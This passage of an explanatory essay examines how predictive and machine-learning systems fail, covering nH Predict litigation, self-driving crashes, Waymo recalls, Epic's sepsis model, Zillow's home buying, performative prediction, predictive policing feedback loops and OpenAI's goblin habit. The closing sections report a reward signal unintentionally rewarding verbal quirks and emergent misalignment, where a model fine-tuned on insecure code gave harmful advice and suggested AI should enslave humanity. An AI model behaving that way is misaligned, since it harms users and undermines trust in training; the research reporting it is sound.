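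The court has not yet ruled on who is right about the tool. In February 2025 the judge let only some of the claims proceed, according to Law360's case page. These concern the contract with policyholders. *AI in insurance coverage decisions* (Chipman and Graham, 2026) explains that plan documents said clinicians would make coverage decisions, and the plaintiffs say that using nH Predict broke this promise. UnitedHealth wanted the first stage of evidence-gathering to focus on whether the tool had replaced its physicians, but the court refused in a September 2025 order in *Estate of Gene B. Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group*. In March 2026 the court ordered UnitedHealth to hand over internal records, including any that show whether the company designed the tool to override doctors' judgement.

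The plaintiffs' main theory of damages is that customers overpaid for insurance because they were promised review by clinicians. On 1 September 2026 the court's *Minute Entry* allowed UnitedHealth to add a defence based on the filed-rate doctrine, which generally stops customers from suing over prices that a regulator has approved. The court's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) had set a deadline of 31 December for the plaintiffs to ask to represent a class of policyholders, and had aimed for the case to be ready for trial in December 2027. In September the judge told both sides to propose new dates, so these dates may slip. Even if the plaintiffs win, the case might not settle whether nH Predict is accurate, because an insurer can break a promise about who decides and still reach the right decision.

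### A good prediction can lead to a poor decision

Wang and colleagues argue that problems like these are inherent in a class of systems they call "predictive optimization". These systems use machine learning to predict a future outcome for an individual, and the prediction becomes the basis for a decision about that person. Wang and colleagues collected 47 examples from 387 articles, reports and web pages, and studied eight of those examples closely.

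"Against Predictive Optimization" lists target-construct mismatch as one of its seven objections, meaning that the label is only a proxy for what the decision-maker cares about. Arrests, for example, depend on where police patrol as well as on who commits crimes. Sometimes the decision-maker's goal also differs from the public's. Police may want to issue more speeding tickets when the public wants safer roads, so even a perfect prediction of tickets would serve only the police.

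Even when the label is exactly right, a decision-maker also needs to know what difference an action will make, and a prediction of what will happen doesn't provide this. A model may correctly predict that a student will leave college, but extra tutoring won't help if the student is moving to another city. The hospital programme has the same problem because, as Obermeyer and colleagues point out, health systems assume that the patients with the greatest needs will benefit most.

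Suppose one patient has a 60% chance of going into hospital next year, which the programme would lower to 55%. Another has a 30% chance, which it would lower to 15%. A model that ranks patients by risk puts the first ahead, although the programme would reduce the second patient's risk by three times as many percentage points. Predicting illness instead of cost doesn't fix this. The hospital would have to estimate the programme's effect on different patients, ideally by offering places at random for a while, and that takes time and money.

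Some decisions need only a prediction. Economists who favour these systems give the example of carrying an umbrella, which has no effect on the rain. Wang and colleagues say they found no real policy problem this simple. Past treatment can also mislead a model. In one case they cite, a model learned that asthma patients had a low risk of returning to hospital, because doctors had often sent them to intensive care, where they got better treatment. Using that prediction to decide who could do without intensive care would have endangered those patients.

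Wang and colleagues conclude that predictive optimization is illegitimate by default, and that developers should have to show that a system is not harmful. They think redesign can't easily remove the objections. Obermeyer and colleagues are more hopeful and call label biases fixable. The manufacturer's test supports them on label bias, since changing the label removed most of the measured gap without any new modelling technique. But the test didn't measure whether the programme helped the people selected for it, so it doesn't answer the objection about decisions.

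### Whether people would choose better

People also rely on poor proxies. A doctor may choose patients for extra care by who turns up to appointments, and an admissions officer may judge applicants by the name of their school. Human judgement is also inconsistent, and people often can't say what they are trying to achieve. Wang and colleagues accept much of this as an explanation of why predictive systems appeal to institutions.

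Obermeyer and colleagues have some evidence that doctors' decisions corrected very little of the tool's bias. Doctors at the hospital could see information from patients' health records and insurance claims before deciding whether to enrol them. The patients who entered the programme were 19.2% Black and had 3.3% of all the active chronic conditions in the sample. Picking at random among patients with similar scores would have given 18.3% and 3.4%, while picking those with the worst predicted health from the same group would have given 26.9% and 6.4%. The doctors were therefore no better than chance at finding the patients with the most conditions.

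This comparison is not entirely fair to the doctors. They were responding to the tool's scores, so the comparison doesn't show whom they would have chosen without the tool. Enrolment also depended on administrative factors, such as which practice a patient attended. And a doctor may have had a good reason to pass over a very sick patient who was unlikely to benefit.

The cost data also reflect human decisions, because doctors' and patients' choices helped create the gap in spending. People can look up a model's label, test it and replace it by changing one column of data, but they can't retrain thousands of doctors that way. Obermeyer and colleagues could find the fault because the tool had a single written objective. But a bad label affects every hospital that buys the tool.

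A simple formula is another alternative to a model or a doctor's instinct. Wang and colleagues cite research in which well-designed formulas that people can work out by hand were about as accurate as machine learning across a range of tasks. A hospital that has decided to prioritize the sickest patients could start by counting each patient's chronic conditions, and buy a model only if the model finds the right patients more often than the count does.

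## Missing categories, leaked answers and corrupted data

A model with a suitable target label can still fail because its categories or inputs are faulty. The designers may have left out a category for some kind of event, an input may already contain the answer, or a supplier may send bad records. Testing often misses these faults because the tests contain them too.

### A pedestrian where the software expected none

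On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, hit and killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road. The car was driving itself with an operator behind the wheel, and its sensors had detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the crash. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, explains in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) why the car still hit her.

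The software first classified each object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other", then used the class to assign a likely goal. A bicycle in a traffic lane, for example, would probably continue along it. The software assigned no goal to objects classed as "other" and treated them as stationary. It also assigned no goal to pedestrians unless they were near a crosswalk, and this woman wasn't. It then combined the goal with the object's past movements to predict its path, but it discarded those movements whenever the class changed.

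| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
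| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The software could have predicted from the woman's speed and direction that she would cross away from a crosswalk, but only if it had kept classifying her as a pedestrian, which it never did. A correct prediction 3.9 seconds before impact would have left the car more than enough room to stop. It was then about 243 feet from the point of impact, and a simple calculation from its speed and the software's braking limits gives a stopping distance of about 140 feet.

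By 1.2 seconds before impact, stopping in time required harder braking than the software allowed. Uber had programmed a one-second pause for this situation, during which the car would not brake while the software checked the hazard or the operator took over. The car did not alert the operator when the pause began. After the pause, the car would brake fully only if that could still prevent a crash. Otherwise it would sound an alert and slow gradually, even if braking hard would make the crash less severe. The car hit the woman at 39 mph.

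Uber had added the pause because it worried about false alarms, which was reasonable since a car that brakes hard for no reason can cause a crash. In 25 of the 37 earlier crashes and incidents involving Uber's test cars in self-driving mode, another vehicle had hit the test car from behind. But the pause made the operator the main protection in an emergency, and she had spent about a third of the drive looking down towards the console where she had put her phone. The NTSB named her distraction as the probable cause of the crash and Uber's poor risk assessment as a contributing factor. It concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the woman or reduce the impact.

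Uber's system also switched off the emergency braking that Volvo had built into the car, partly because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the woman's movements. Volvo's braking system avoided her in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, so the real results might have been worse.

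Uber's fleet had driven this route about 50,000 times, so more driving was no substitute for looking for the fault. Engineers could have staged a test in which someone pushed a bicycle across an empty road far from any crosswalk. They could also have compared predicted paths with actual ones in the logs, starting with objects whose class kept changing. After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's history when its class changes.

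### A person under the car

On 2 October 2023, a hit-and-run driver in San Francisco struck a woman who was crossing against the signal and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi. The taxi, which belonged to the General Motors (GM) subsidiary Cruise, ran over her and stopped. About a twentieth of a second later it started moving again to pull over, dragging her 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) reconstructs the sequence from two investigations that Cruise commissioned.

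Cruise explained that the software misclassified the impact as a side collision, which led the car to pull over instead of making an emergency stop. The car's body had blocked its laser sensors' view of the woman, and the software had lost track of her just before the impact. A mapping error also contributed, because the car was already in the outermost lane and did not need to pull over. One of the car's cameras showed her legs throughout, but the software detected them only briefly and never identified them. The car stopped because her body had made a wheel slip, which the software treated as a problem with the car's motion. Otherwise, it might have dragged her up to 100 feet.

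Engineers hired by Cruise found no hardware or software failure, but this is not reassuring, because the design itself did not allow for a pedestrian who disappears after a collision. Some Cruise staff thought it unrealistic to expect the car to track someone through a crash like this, and one called it an "insane hypothetical". Koopman replies that a driverless car must cope with other people's crashes. The investigators' figures also show that the taxi would have missed the pedestrian if it had braked as soon as she entered its lane, although Cruise called the collision unavoidable.

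Koopman argues that a car that has probably hit a person and then lost track of them should not move without approval from a remote operator. Cruise's remote staff connected within five seconds, but by then the car was already moving. The rule would leave more cars stopped in traffic after minor bumps, and Cruise was already in conflict with the city over cars blocking streets and emergency crews. Those delays do some harm, but little compared with moving a car while someone is trapped beneath it.

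The company's response did it further damage. More than 100 employees knew about the dragging before Cruise met officials the next day. Staff played, or tried to play, a video that showed it, but connection problems probably hid that part in three meetings, and nobody described it aloud. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. Cruise then stopped all its driving nationwide, lost its chief executive and cut 24% of its workforce. A law firm it had hired found no proof that staff had set out to mislead regulators. However, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, the company later accepted responsibility for filing a false record with intent to influence the investigation and agreed to pay $500,000.

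In December 2024 GM stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis, after investing more than $10 billion in the company since 2016. Reuters' *GM to exit loss-making Cruise robotaxi business* (2024) quotes GM's reasons as growing competition and the time and money needed to expand. The crash probably made both problems worse, but it would be wrong to count the whole investment as the cost of one misclassified impact.

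### An update that affected an older feature

In September 2025 Waymo, the driverless taxi company owned by Alphabet, widely deployed an update that changed how its cars predicted the behaviour of other road users. After the update, cars that had stopped for a school bus sometimes drove on while its red lights were still flashing. Drivers must stop for these lights because children may be crossing. The cars drove on because an older feature kept them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles, and with the new predictions the software sometimes registered a car waiting for a school bus as blocking it.

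Waymo gave this explanation in a recall filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) covers 3,067 vehicles and lists 12 citations between 25 September and 14 November, with no collisions. Waymo's monitoring detected the first known case on 22 September, and the company finished installing a fix on 17 November.

A general safety metric could easily have missed the fault. NHTSA estimated that Waymo's cars drove about two million miles a week, which works out to roughly one citation per 1.2 million miles. The number of violations per encounter with a stopped school bus would be more useful. Waymo could have calculated this before the launch by running the new software on recorded encounters and checking whether the cars stayed still.

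The fix did not end the violations, and in one later case a human check introduced the error. According to the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus on 12 January 2026 and sent a remote assistant a prompt asking whether the bus had active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the bus's extended stop arms. Five other vehicles also passed the bus.

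On 9 November 2026 NHTSA began investigating whether the fix was adequate, covering 2,895 vehicles. Most of the reported incidents happened after Waymo said the fix was complete, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Schools in Austin had recorded 19 violations and schools in Atlanta six. Waymo says it has had no school bus citation since March, according to St-Pierre's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions liées* (2026). Both statements can be true if the later incidents happened mostly in the winter, or if some did not lead to a citation.

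Other unusual situations have also led to recalls. In May 2026 Waymo recalled cars that might slow but not stop for a flooded lane, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports two more recalls on 30 November, each covering 4,488 vehicles. One concerned cars that did not stay stopped for police hand signals, a problem Waymo had already fixed. The other concerned cars that entered closed freeway lanes. Waymo has no final fix for that, so it is sensibly keeping its cars off freeways in the meantime.

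The company also says its cars have 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers. If so, the cars could be much safer than people overall and still be worse around school buses, because those encounters are a small part of their driving.

### Asthma as a sign of low risk

Medical models can fail less visibly when the data reflect what doctors have already done. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) recounts the asthma case that Wang and colleagues cite. The case comes from a mid-1990s project to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could treat low-risk patients at home.

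The project's most accurate model was a neural network, with an AUC of 0.86. The AUC is the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to one who survived, so guessing scores 0.5. Logistic regression, a simpler method, scored 0.77. A third method, which produced readable rules, learned from the same data that asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia. Doctors recognised that patients with asthma died less often because they usually received intensive care.

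Suppose that 20% of asthma patients would die with ordinary care, but a hospital gives them intensive care and only 5% die, compared with 10% of other patients. A model trained on the hospital's records will correctly predict a 5% risk of death for asthma patients. If the hospital uses the model to decide whom to send home, it will send asthma patients home first, even though they most need to stay. More records won't help, and neither will testing the model on past patients, because the asthma patients among them also received intensive care.

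The team decided not to use the neural network because it had probably learned the same pattern, and nobody could read it to find out what else it had learned. Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained a model on data from about 14,000 pneumonia patients. It was roughly as accurate as the best alternatives, and it displayed the effect of each factor as a graph. The graphs showed the asthma pattern and a similar one for patients with a history of chest pain. Doctors could inspect and correct the graphs.

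This check works only if somebody recognises that a pattern is wrong. Asthma was an easy case because every doctor knows it is dangerous. A misleading effect that looked medically plausible would probably go unnoticed.

### Sepsis alerts that followed the doctors

Leakage occurs when a model's inputs include information that would not be available, or useful, at the moment of prediction. A well-known example is the sepsis model sold by Epic, a large American supplier of electronic health records. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. The model gives hospital patients a regularly updated risk score and can alert staff when the score is high. According to Ross's *Epic overhauls popular sepsis algorithm criticized for faulty alarms* (2022), a report for the health news site STAT, one of the model's inputs was whether a doctor had ordered antibiotics.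 Doctors usually order antibiotics because they already suspect an infection, so this input improves the prediction when doctors least need it.

Epic had reported AUCs of 0.76 to 0.83 for its sepsis model. Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, tested the model on 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital and found an AUC of 0.63. At an alert threshold within Epic's recommended range, the model flagged 6,971 stays but missed 1,709 of the 2,552 with sepsis. Only 843 of the flagged stays involved sepsis, so staff would have had to assess about eight flagged patients to find one with it. Doctors had failed to give antibiotics promptly in only 183 of those 843 cases, so there were 38 alerts for each patient whom the model might have helped to get antibiotics sooner.

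Epic objected that the study did not reflect the tuning a hospital should do before using the model. Tuning can move the threshold to produce fewer alerts or fewer missed cases, but moving it doesn't change the AUC.

Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) examined the timing in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, using 77,582 stays at the same hospital. When they counted all scores up to the point when a patient met the criteria for sepsis, the AUC was 0.62. When they removed scores that came after signs that doctors had recognised the problem, such as a blood culture or an order for antibiotics, the AUC fell to 0.47, slightly worse than guessing. Any hospital could run this check on its own records before buying a model.

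Alerts from a model with a poor AUC may still help patients. Tarabichi, Cheng and colleagues (2022) randomly assigned 598 patients at an emergency department in Cleveland to care with or without alerts from Epic's sepsis model. Patients in the alert group received antibiotics after a median of 2.3 hours, compared with 3.0 hours for the others, and spent more days alive and out of hospital. The alerts also went to pharmacists, who could help speed up treatment, so the result depends partly on how the hospital organised its response. Emergency patients have also just arrived, so doctors have less time to spot sepsis before the model flags it.

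Ross reported in October 2022 that Epic had changed the model to rely less on antibiotic orders and to use a more widely accepted definition of sepsis. Epic also recommended that hospitals train the new version on their own patients' data before using it. These changes address the main criticisms. The Michigan studies used data from 2018 to 2020, so they do not measure how well the new version works.

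### Bad data at Unity

Bad data can also damage a model that was working well. Unity makes software for building video games and runs a network that places advertisements in them. Its Audience Pinpointer tool predicts which players are likely to install an advertised game and spend money on it. In May 2022 the company told investors that it had taken in bad data from a large customer and lost the value of part of its training data, and that a separate fault in its platform had made Pinpointer less accurate.

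Unity forecast about $110 million in damage for 2022, covering lost revenue, the cost of rebuilding and retraining the models, and delays to new features during the repair. It cut its revenue forecast for the year from about $1.5 billion to between $1.35 billion and $1.425 billion, and its shares lost more than a third of their value the next day. Unity did not explain what was wrong with the data or how much of the loss came from each fault.

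An invented example shows how such a fault can go unnoticed. One ad view in 100 leads to a purchase, and a fifth of the network's records come from one customer. An error in that customer's system then makes its records show five purchases per 100 views. The customer's recorded rate rises fivefold, but the rate across the network rises from 1 to 1.8 per 100, which a busy team might attribute to a popular new game. Checking each customer's data before training would catch the jump, and saved copies of the earlier model and data would let the team restore them. Unity said it was adding monitoring, alerts and recovery systems.

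### Why small faults travel

In ordinary software, engineers can often change one component without affecting the others, as long as it still does the same job. *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (Sculley, Holt and colleagues, 2015), a paper by engineers at Google, explains why this is harder with machine learning. ("Technical debt" is the extra work that shortcuts in building software create later.) A model mixes its inputs together, so changing one input can change how much weight the model gives to all the others. The paper calls this principle "Changing Anything Changes Everything".

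As a result, even correcting an input can do harm. If an input has always read too high, a model trained on it will have adjusted to the error, so its predictions become worse when another team repairs the input without warning. Similarly, in Waymo's recall, a change to the prediction software made an existing feature misbehave. People can also forget that a model depends on an input. In one of the paper's examples, a company changes its product numbering but leaves both the old and new numbers in a model. A year later someone deletes the code that supplies the old numbers, and the model suddenly gets worse.

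Sculley and colleagues suggest keeping a fixed version of each input until engineers have tested the new one. This protects the model from unexpected changes, but the old version gradually goes out of date, and someone has to maintain both. They also recommend regularly removing inputs one at a time to find those the model doesn't need. Their advice comes from experience, and the paper doesn't measure how common these faults are.

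Sambasivan, Kapania and colleagues (2021) come closer to an estimate in *"Everyone wants to do the model work, not the data work"*. They interviewed 53 people building AI for high-stakes uses, such as health care and conservation, in India, the United States, and East and West Africa. The accounts of 49 interviewees (92%) included at least one data cascade, a chain of problems that starts with an early fault in data and grows as later work builds on it, and 45% included two or more.

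The interviewees were not a random sample, and the researchers relied on what people told them without inspecting the data, so these figures do not show that 92% of AI projects fail in this way. Someone describing years of work is also likely to recall at least one serious data problem. The interviews are better evidence of how cascades begin. The most common cause, reported by 55%, was that real-world conditions were messier than those in the training data. One interviewee said that a drop of oil or water could blur a medical image enough for a model to mistake healthy tissue for cancer.

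Another cause, reported by 32%, was a conflict over rewards. Developers needed careful records from nurses, farmers and other field workers, who often had to collect them on top of their normal jobs without extra pay.

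## How selection and feedback enlarge small errors

Data cascades start with faulty data, but errors can also grow after a company deploys a sound model. The company acts on only some of the cases it scores, and these may be the ones the model got most wrong. The model's decisions can also change the data engineers use to train the next version.

### Buying the houses the model overvalued

Zillow runs the most visited property website in the United States. In 2018 it began buying houses through a service called Zillow Offers. An owner answered some questions online and soon received a cash offer, which Zillow based largely on a model's estimate of the house's value. Zillow then made light repairs and resold the house. Companies that do this are called iBuyers.

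On 2 November 2021 Zillow (2021) announced that it would close the service. In its third-quarter results, it cut the recorded value of its unsold houses by about $304 million because it had paid more for them than it now expected to get. It forecast another $240 million to $265 million of losses in the fourth quarter and planned to cut about 25% of its staff.

Part of the danger in this business is a selection effect, a bias that arises because the cases a system acts on are not a random sample of the cases it scored. Suppose a company makes offers on many houses, each worth $300,000. The offers are right on average, and their errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5%, or $15,000. Each owner knows what the house is worth and sells only if the offer is higher. Half the offers are too high, so half the owners accept. On the houses it buys, the company overpays by an average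 of

$15,000 × √(2/π) ≈ 0.8 × $15,000 ≈ $12,000

or 4% of the price. If it buys 5,000 houses, it loses $60 million. A test on a random sample of past sales would not reveal the problem, because the model's average error there is zero. The bias is the same as with the fifty button designs, except that here the owners do the selecting.

If the company lowers every offer by $15,000, an owner sells only if the model overvalued the house by more than that amount. Only 16% of owners accept, and the company still overpays them by about $7,900 on average. Under these assumptions, no discount can produce a profit, because owners never sell for less than their house is worth.

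Real iBuyers can make money because some owners will accept a lower price for a quick sale. Buchak, Matvos and colleagues found in *Why is Intermediating Houses so Difficult?* (2020) that iBuyers paid 3.6% less than other buyers for similar houses, or about $9,000 less. Suppose every owner in the example would accept $15,000 less than the house is worth, and the company bids $15,000 below its estimate. Half the owners still accept, but the company now pays an average of $3,000 less than the true value. If the model's typical error doubles to 10%, the same bidding rule loses about $9,000 a house.

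Buchak and colleagues also found signs of adverse selection, in which owners use what the algorithm misses. An owner knows about the view from a window or the state of the neighbour's garden, but a model can't easily capture either. iBuyers earned their lowest returns on houses that were hard to price from standard features, and they bought none of the hardest quarter, even in cities where they were active. Such houses may also be difficult to resell, which could explain part of the low returns. The data end in 2018, so they show a risk of the business but not how much it cost Zillow.

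### What else went wrong at Zillow

Selection alone would tend to produce a steady loss, but Zillow's results swung in both directions. On a call with investors, Zillow's chief executive, Rich Barton, said the company had aimed to stay within two percentage points of breaking even. It made 5.76% on its houses in the second quarter of 2021 and expected to lose between 5% and 7% in the fourth. Zillow had to predict prices three to six months ahead, and during the pandemic its errors were much larger than its simulations had suggested were possible.

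An error in forecasting the whole market affects every house at once. If a company owns 10,000 houses worth $300,000 each and prices are 5% below its forecast, it loses $150 million, however well its model compares one house with another. *Zillow's house-flipping unit was vastly overpaying in some cities* (Kahn, 2021) describes a Bank of America review of more than 300 houses that Zillow had listed for resale. The bank concluded that Zillow had paid so much in some places that even a mild cooling of the market could hurt the company.

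Zillow was also growing fast. Barton said the business would be consistently profitable only at a large scale. In the third quarter the company bought 9,680 houses and sold 3,032, according to Michigan Public (2021). It couldn't find enough workers to renovate the houses, so it held them longer and prices had more time to move.

Amit Seru, one of Buchak's co-authors, puts more of the blame on Zillow's pursuit of market share. In Kiger's *Flip Flop* (2021), he says the company entered the market late, bought unusual houses and then began bidding more for ordinary ones than its own model's estimates. If he is right, a better model would not have stopped Zillow from knowingly paying above those estimates.

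The expected write-downs were as much as $569 million, or about $30,000 for each house Zillow held. This is far more than the selection effect in the example, so other causes probably accounted for most of the loss. Zillow (2022) later told shareholders that it had sold houses faster and on better terms than projected, so its forecast of the losses was also inaccurate.

### Predictions that change what they predict

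Zillow's estimates affected which houses it bought, but in other businesses, acting on a prediction changes the outcome itself. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a bank that charges an applicant a higher interest rate because it thinks they are likely to default. The higher payments make default more likely. The paper calls such predictions performative.

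Perdomo and colleagues write D(θ) for the data that result when an institution uses a model θ. Each time engineers retrain, they choose the model that would have worked best on the data produced under the previous one:

θ(next) = the θ with the lowest average error on D(θ(current))

Suppose 10% of a group of borrowers would default at the bank's basic interest rate. Each percentage point of predicted risk raises their interest enough to add 0.3 points to the actual default rate. The bank first predicts 10%, and 13% default. It retrains and predicts 13%, but 13.9% default. The next prediction is 13.9%, and 14.2% default. The predictions settle at about 14.3%, where they match the actual default rate.

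A model like this is "performatively stable", meaning that retraining it on the data it produces would not change it. An auditor who compared its predictions with the bank's records would find nothing wrong. But about four more borrowers in every hundred would default than if the bank charged everyone its basic rate.

A stable model doesn't always have the lowest possible error. Perdomo and colleagues imagine a coin whose bias shifts towards whatever the model predicts. In one version, the stable model predicts heads 64% of the time and is exactly right. A model that predicts 75% has a lower average squared error, even though heads then comes up only 67.5% of the time, because a more lopsided coin is easier to predict. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in another paper called *Performative Prediction*, describe a similar choice for platforms, which can predict people better by learning more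 about them or by steering them to be more predictable. In an example from *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021), retraining leads to a stable model with the highest possible error.

Whether retraining settles down depends on how strongly the predictions affect the data. Perdomo and colleagues prove that each round multiplies the difference between any two starting models by at most

ε × β / γ

Here ε measures how far the data move when the model changes. For the error measure that training minimises, β is the limit on how abruptly the slope can change, and γ is the minimum curvature. If the result is below one, retraining converges on a single stable model. In the bank example it is 0.3, so a mistake in the first prediction shrinks by 70% with each retraining.

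If the result is one or more, retraining may never settle. The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) points out that a prediction can also make itself false. Suppose an app sends all its drivers to the emptier of two roads. That road fills up, so after retraining the app sends everyone to the other one, and it keeps switching between them.

These theorems assume that a given model always produces the same data, whatever came before it. In lending, earlier decisions can affect the data too. Someone who defaulted because of last year's interest rate still has a bad credit record when the bank introduces a better model.

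### Two districts and one officer

Predictive policing programs use past crime records to decide where to send patrols. Officers find crimes where they patrol, and those crimes then enter the records. Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, examine this loop with a model of one officer and two districts, A and B. An urn holds n_A balls for district A and n_B for district B, which represent the crimes on record. Each day:

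1. The officer goes to A with probability n_A / (n_A + n_B), and otherwise to B.
2. The officer finds a crime with probability λ_A in A, or λ_B in B.
3. If the officer finds one, the program adds a ball for that district.

The chance of adding a ball for A is therefore λ_A × n_A / (n_A + n_B), which is A's crime rate multiplied by its share of patrols. The program treats the result as if it reflected only A's crime rate.

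Ensign and colleagues prove that if the two districts' rates differ at all, even 10% against 11%, the district with the higher rate eventually gets all the patrols. If the rates are equal, the final split of patrols is random and depends on the initial records. If each district starts with one ball in the urn, every possible split is equally likely.

As a simplified example, suppose a police department makes 1,000 patrols per round, split evenly at first between areas A and B, where the crime rates are 10% and 11%. In each later round, it divides the patrols in proportion to the crimes it found in the previous round.

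| Round | Patrols in A | Patrols in B | Crimes found in A | Crimes found in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 500 | 50 | 55 |
| 2 | 476 | 524 | 48 | 58 |
| 3 | 452 | 548 | 45 | 60 |
| 10 | 298 | 702 | 30 | 77 |
| 25 | 92 | 908 | 9 | 100 |
| 50 | 9 | 991 | 1 | 109 |

Ensign and colleagues think each district's share of patrols should match its share of crime. The department achieves this in round 2, because the even patrols in round 1 let it compare the districts fairly. After that, it finds more crime in B partly because it has sent more officers there, treats the extra crime as new evidence and sends still more.

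The original urn never loses a ball, so old records keep their influence and the shift is much slower. If it starts with 100 balls for each district, it takes roughly 240,000 patrols for B's share to reach 61%. The theorem describes the very long run, and a small difference in crime rates would matter sooner in a program that discards old data. Ensign and colleagues also tested PredPol, a commercial program, which trained on the previous 180 days of data in their simulation.

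They ran the urn with figures from Oakland, California, and gave each ball a 1% chance of disappearing each day. They took the starting counts, 609 incidents in one district and 379 in another, from police records, and the true daily rates, 3.69 and 2.82, from estimates of drug use. At those rates, the first district should have received 56.7% of the patrols, but its share converged to 100% over 1,000 simulated days. Adding crimes reported by residents reduced the error but didn't remove it.

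The proposed correction discards some of the crimes that patrols find. When an officer finds one in A, the program keeps the record with a probability equal to B's share of patrols, and vice versa. Suppose both districts have a crime rate of 10%, but A gets 900 patrols and B gets 100. Officers find 90 crimes in A and 10 in B. The program keeps a tenth of the records from A and nine tenths of those from B, which leaves nine for each district. In the Oakland simulations, the corrected urn settled near the right split. The correction also worked for PredPol without any change to the program, although PredPol's predictions remained noisy.

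This evidence comes from simulations, so it doesn't establish that this runaway feedback has occurred in any city's patrols. The model assumes that officers and residents record crime at its true rate everywhere. Ensign and colleagues acknowledge that real crime reports are skewed by area and type of crime, so their correction might fail. Perdomo and colleagues note that patrols may also deter crime. A heavily patrolled district would then produce fewer records per visit, which would weaken the feedback loop.

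The risk of a feedback loop depends largely on where a police department's data come from. Burglary victims usually call the police, but drug users don't report themselves, so a program trained on drug arrests would be more vulnerable than one trained on burglary reports. To check for a loop, a department would have to log where its officers spend their time and compare the crimes they find per hour with an independent measure of crime, such as a survey of residents.

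### Goblins in ChatGPT

Companies train new language models partly on text written by their earlier ones, which can create a feedback loop. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a mostly harmless case.

In November 2025, after users complained that GPT-5.1 was overfamiliar, OpenAI investigated the model's verbal habits. A safety researcher who had seen the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked for them to be included in the check. Since the model's launch, ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen by 175% and its use of "gremlin" by 52%, typically in metaphors. The increases didn't seem especially alarming at the time.

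Mentions of the creatures became even more common with GPT-5.4, and this time staff found a pattern. One of the personalities users could choose in ChatGPT, "Nerdy", came with instructions to be playful. It produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of all mentions of goblins, about 78 times as many per response as the rest of ChatGPT.

Staff then compared training responses to the same task with and without the words "goblin" or "gremlin". In 76.2% of the datasets they audited, a reward signal meant to encourage the Nerdy style tended to give higher scores to responses containing either word. Nobody had intended to reward these words, or to reward flattery with the thumbs-up signal in the GPT-4o update.

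This signal applied only when the model had the Nerdy instructions. But as goblins became more common in those responses during training, they increased by nearly the same proportion in responses without the instructions. Some of the model's responses then went into the data for supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate examples, so the next model's examples included goblins. A search of GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data found many mentions of goblins, and further investigation found similar habits involving raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons.

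OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward signal and filtered creature words from its training data. These changes came too late for GPT-5.5, which was already in training when staff found the cause. GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 had. The Decoder reports that OpenAI resorted to instructing Codex, its coding tool, not to mention such creatures unless they were "absolutely and unambiguously relevant".

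The evidence that the reward signal encouraged the goblin habit is strong, because staff compared responses to the same tasks. The evidence that reused text passed the habit to GPT-5.5 is weaker, because OpenAI found the words in the data but didn't report training a version of the model without them. The habit was also unusually easy to trace by counting words. A habit of sounding slightly too confident could spread in the same way, and a word search would not find it.

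### Insecure code and broader misbehaviour

The goblin habit kept the same form as it spread, but in other experiments, training a model to do one bad thing has led it to do quite different bad things. Betley and colleagues discovered this effect, which they call emergent misalignment, and published their results in *Nature* in January 2026.

Researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests paired with answers that contained security flaws. According to Nature Asia's Japanese-language summary, the resulting model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also gave misaligned answers, such as harmful advice, to a selected set of unrelated questions about 20% of the time, compared with 0% for the original model. When asked for philosophical reflections, it suggested that AI should enslave humanity.

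*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) recounts that the effect did not appear when the researchers trained on secure code, or on insecure code that they presented as educational. The educational version is the more informative control. It was insecure but did no broad damage, so the model seems to have responded to what the other insecure examples implied about the person or system writing them.

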